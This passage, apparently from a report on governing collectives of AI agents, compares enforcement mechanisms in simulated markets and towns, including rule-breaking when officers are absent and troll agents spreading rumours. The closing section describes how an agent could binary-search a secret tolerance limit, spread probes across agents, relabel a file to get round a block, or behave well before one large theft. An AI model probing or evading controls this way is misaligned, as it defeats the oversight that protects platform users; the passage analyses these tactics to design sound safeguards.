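In separate games, Qwen, one of the reasoning models, often defected after working out only the current round's payoff. When Jung and colleagues reminded it that the best move in one round may not give the highest total payoff, it distinguished much better between generous and exploitative opponents. The same reminder made no useful difference to Llama.

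#### When the enforcers leave

A tolerant collective may also have to cope with gaps in enforcement. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town with traffic signals, a burning café and, in some runs, traffic officers. An added decision step let the agents break a rule only if obeying it would cause real harm, the violation was minimal and no lawful alternative existed.

During the fire, agents broke the rules at 5% of opportunities when they were close to an officer and at 65% when they were far away. The next day, with no fire and no officers, two commuters broke the rules at 4% to 9% of opportunities, depending on the model. The rate was 3% to 8% in runs that had never had officers. Compliance seems to have lasted after the officers left, but this is a weak test because the fire, which was the main reason to break a rule, was also gone. In Gupta and colleagues' fishery,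 where the temptation remained, cooperation declined soon after punishment stopped.

Yehia and colleagues' evidence on copying is stronger. In their test, scripted pedestrians jaywalked in front of agents that were late for a meeting. The agents followed them 58% of the time without the added step and 4% of the time with it. When the researchers removed only the requirement for a legitimate reason, the rate was 39%. Some of the late agents might have jaywalked anyway, but the comparison suggests that agents copy much less if they need a better reason than somebody else's example.

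### Eight mechanisms in one market

Most experiments test one remedy at a time, so their results are hard to compare. Ng and Shen tested eight arrangements in the same simulated market. Each agent could make only one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. Agents bartered, and either side of a trade could be cheated, because the agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing.

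Ng and Shen added trolls, simple programs that cheated in every trade, to the original 18 agents. Four joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, so by the end 16 of the 34 agents were persistent defectors. The figures are the average utility of an honest agent, added up over the rounds.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | All 200 rounds |
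|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic penalty ladder | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer punishment | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market with no mechanism beyond talk lost only 11% of its value when nearly half its members were trolls. Agents in every version of the market could see how often each partner had cheated them, and that seems to have been enough to keep trade going. This is good evidence that a collective can tolerate many defectors if its members can avoid them.

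The mediator did best because neither side could cheat in a trade that both had delegated to it. But the comparison does not clearly support Ng and Shen's conclusion that prevention works better than punishment, because peer punishment and the complaints court were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before there were any trolls to punish. Ng and Shen attribute the gap to agents' reluctance to pay for sanctions or file complaints. But if nobody had used these mechanisms, the results should have resembled those for talk alone. Either the agents were using them against each other, or some of the gap is due to chance.

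Chance could have had a large effect on these results, since Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once and with one model, DeepSeek-V3. In later runs with the mediator, replacing the simple trolls with language models given basic instructions to sabotage the market raised honest agents' utility by 14%. That 14% gain is larger than the penalty ladder's lead over talk alone, which was about 7%.

The mediator was also free to use. It beat talk alone by about 1.7 units per agent per round, so running costs above that would have cancelled the benefit. Contracts did much worse than in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, partly because agents had to propose, review and sign each one. Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with talk alone, and broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

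The mediator did not eliminate defectors either. The trolls stayed in the market, and 42% of trades bypassed the mediator. The most damaging trolls tried to make agents less willing to trade by spreading rumours, which a mediator can't stop even if it guarantees delivery. They told agents about a partner's real trades, which anyone could verify, and added claims that nobody could check, such as that the partner was saving its best rates for somebody else. They also sent tempting offers that wasted honest agents' time. In the 50 rounds after these trolls first arrived, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other than in the same period with simple trolls.

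### Blocking some acts and sanctioning the rest

Ng and Shen didn't test combinations of mechanisms, but the cost model suggests that combining them would cost less than using either approach alone. Suppose a collective faces both kinds of violation from the earlier example, minor ones that do 50 units of harm and severe ones that do 5,000. Each kind needs its own enforcement or block.

| Policy | Monthly cost |
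|---|---|
| Monitor and sanction both | 200 + 2,000 = 2,200 |
| Block both | 600 + 600 = 1,200 |
| Block severe violations, sanction minor ones | 600 + 200 = 800 |

To divide acts between the two, a collective has to ask whether it could repair the damage and whether software can recognise the act in advance. In a market for data and services, the answers might look like this:

| Act | Repairable? | Recognisable in advance? | Response |
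|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a confidential file outside | No | Yes, if the file's original restriction is on record | Block |
| Taking goods without delivering | Yes, with a refund | Yes | Offer a mediator |
| Misleading a buyer | Usually, with a refund | Seldom | Monitor and sanction |
| Paying a large sum to a stranger | No, once the money has gone | Only in part | Delay the payment |

A delay is useful when an act is irreversible but software can't tell whether the act is wrong. If the platform holds a large payment for a day, it has time to investigate and can still cancel. The reserve that Rehm gave some fishing groups provided time in a similar way. A delay also slows honest agents, so it should apply only to payments above a certain sum.

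Castro and Liskov's file system already combines the approaches. It tolerates faulty computers by outvoting them, but this doesn't help against a user who has permission to change a file and fills it with rubbish, because every non-faulty computer will carry out the request. The system therefore also restricts what each user may do, which limits the damage, and it can prevent further damage by withdrawing a user's permission consistently across all the computers.

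Stigler noticed a similar division of work between property owners and the police. Owners of valuable property hire their own guards and keep their wealth in forms that are hard to steal, so the public police don't have to protect every dollar equally. Governments also make banknotes hard to copy, which discourages people from counterfeiting in the first place. An AI platform could likewise expect the owner of a sensitive database to restrict access to it, and reserve its own inspections for conduct that no owner can control.

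### Whether tolerance teaches agents where the limits are

A capable agent might use unpunished violations to learn how much rule-breaking is tolerated. Suppose a platform ignores overcharging up to some secret amount between 0 and 128 units. An agent can try 64, then 32 if it was punished or 96 if it wasn't, and keep halving the range. After seven attempts it will know the limit to within one unit, and it can then overcharge by just under that amount indefinitely. The firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, which kept testing the rules after reading them, may have been doing something similar.

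One defector in Chen and colleagues' study explained its last defection by noting that its opponent "has cooperated twice in a row without retaliation". However, it had instructions to exploit trust and had also defected after retaliation, so the opponent's tolerance made no difference to what it did. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents without such instructions become bolder when a collective lets small offences pass.

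An agent that hits a hard limit also learns where it is, often without penalty, and can look for a way round it, as DeepSeek V3.2 did when it relabelled the file in Abdullah X's experiment. Graduated sanctions at least penalise this search. If the platform detects every overcharge above its limit, the agent in the example would expect three or four penalties in its seven attempts, enough to reach or approach expulsion on a four-step ladder. It could instead start below the limit and raise its overcharge in small steps, incurring only one penalty, but that would take much longer. An operator could also spread the attempts over seven agents, so the platform should count offences by operator. Changing the limit at random intervals would make what an agent had learned about it outdated.

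Stigler points out that the chance of detection rises after each arrest because the authorities learn the offender's habits. Even if the monitor's detection rate stays at one in ten, an agent that commits seven offences has a 52% chance of being caught at least once, and an agent that commits twenty has an 88% chance.

But Stigler also concludes that if frequent offenders get caught, a rational criminal will offend very rarely and take a great deal each time, which weakens this reply. An agent could behave perfectly for a year and then commit a single enormous theft. Neither a ladder of penalties nor a record of past offences would give any warning, so the hard limit on what an agent can take at once should apply however good its record is.
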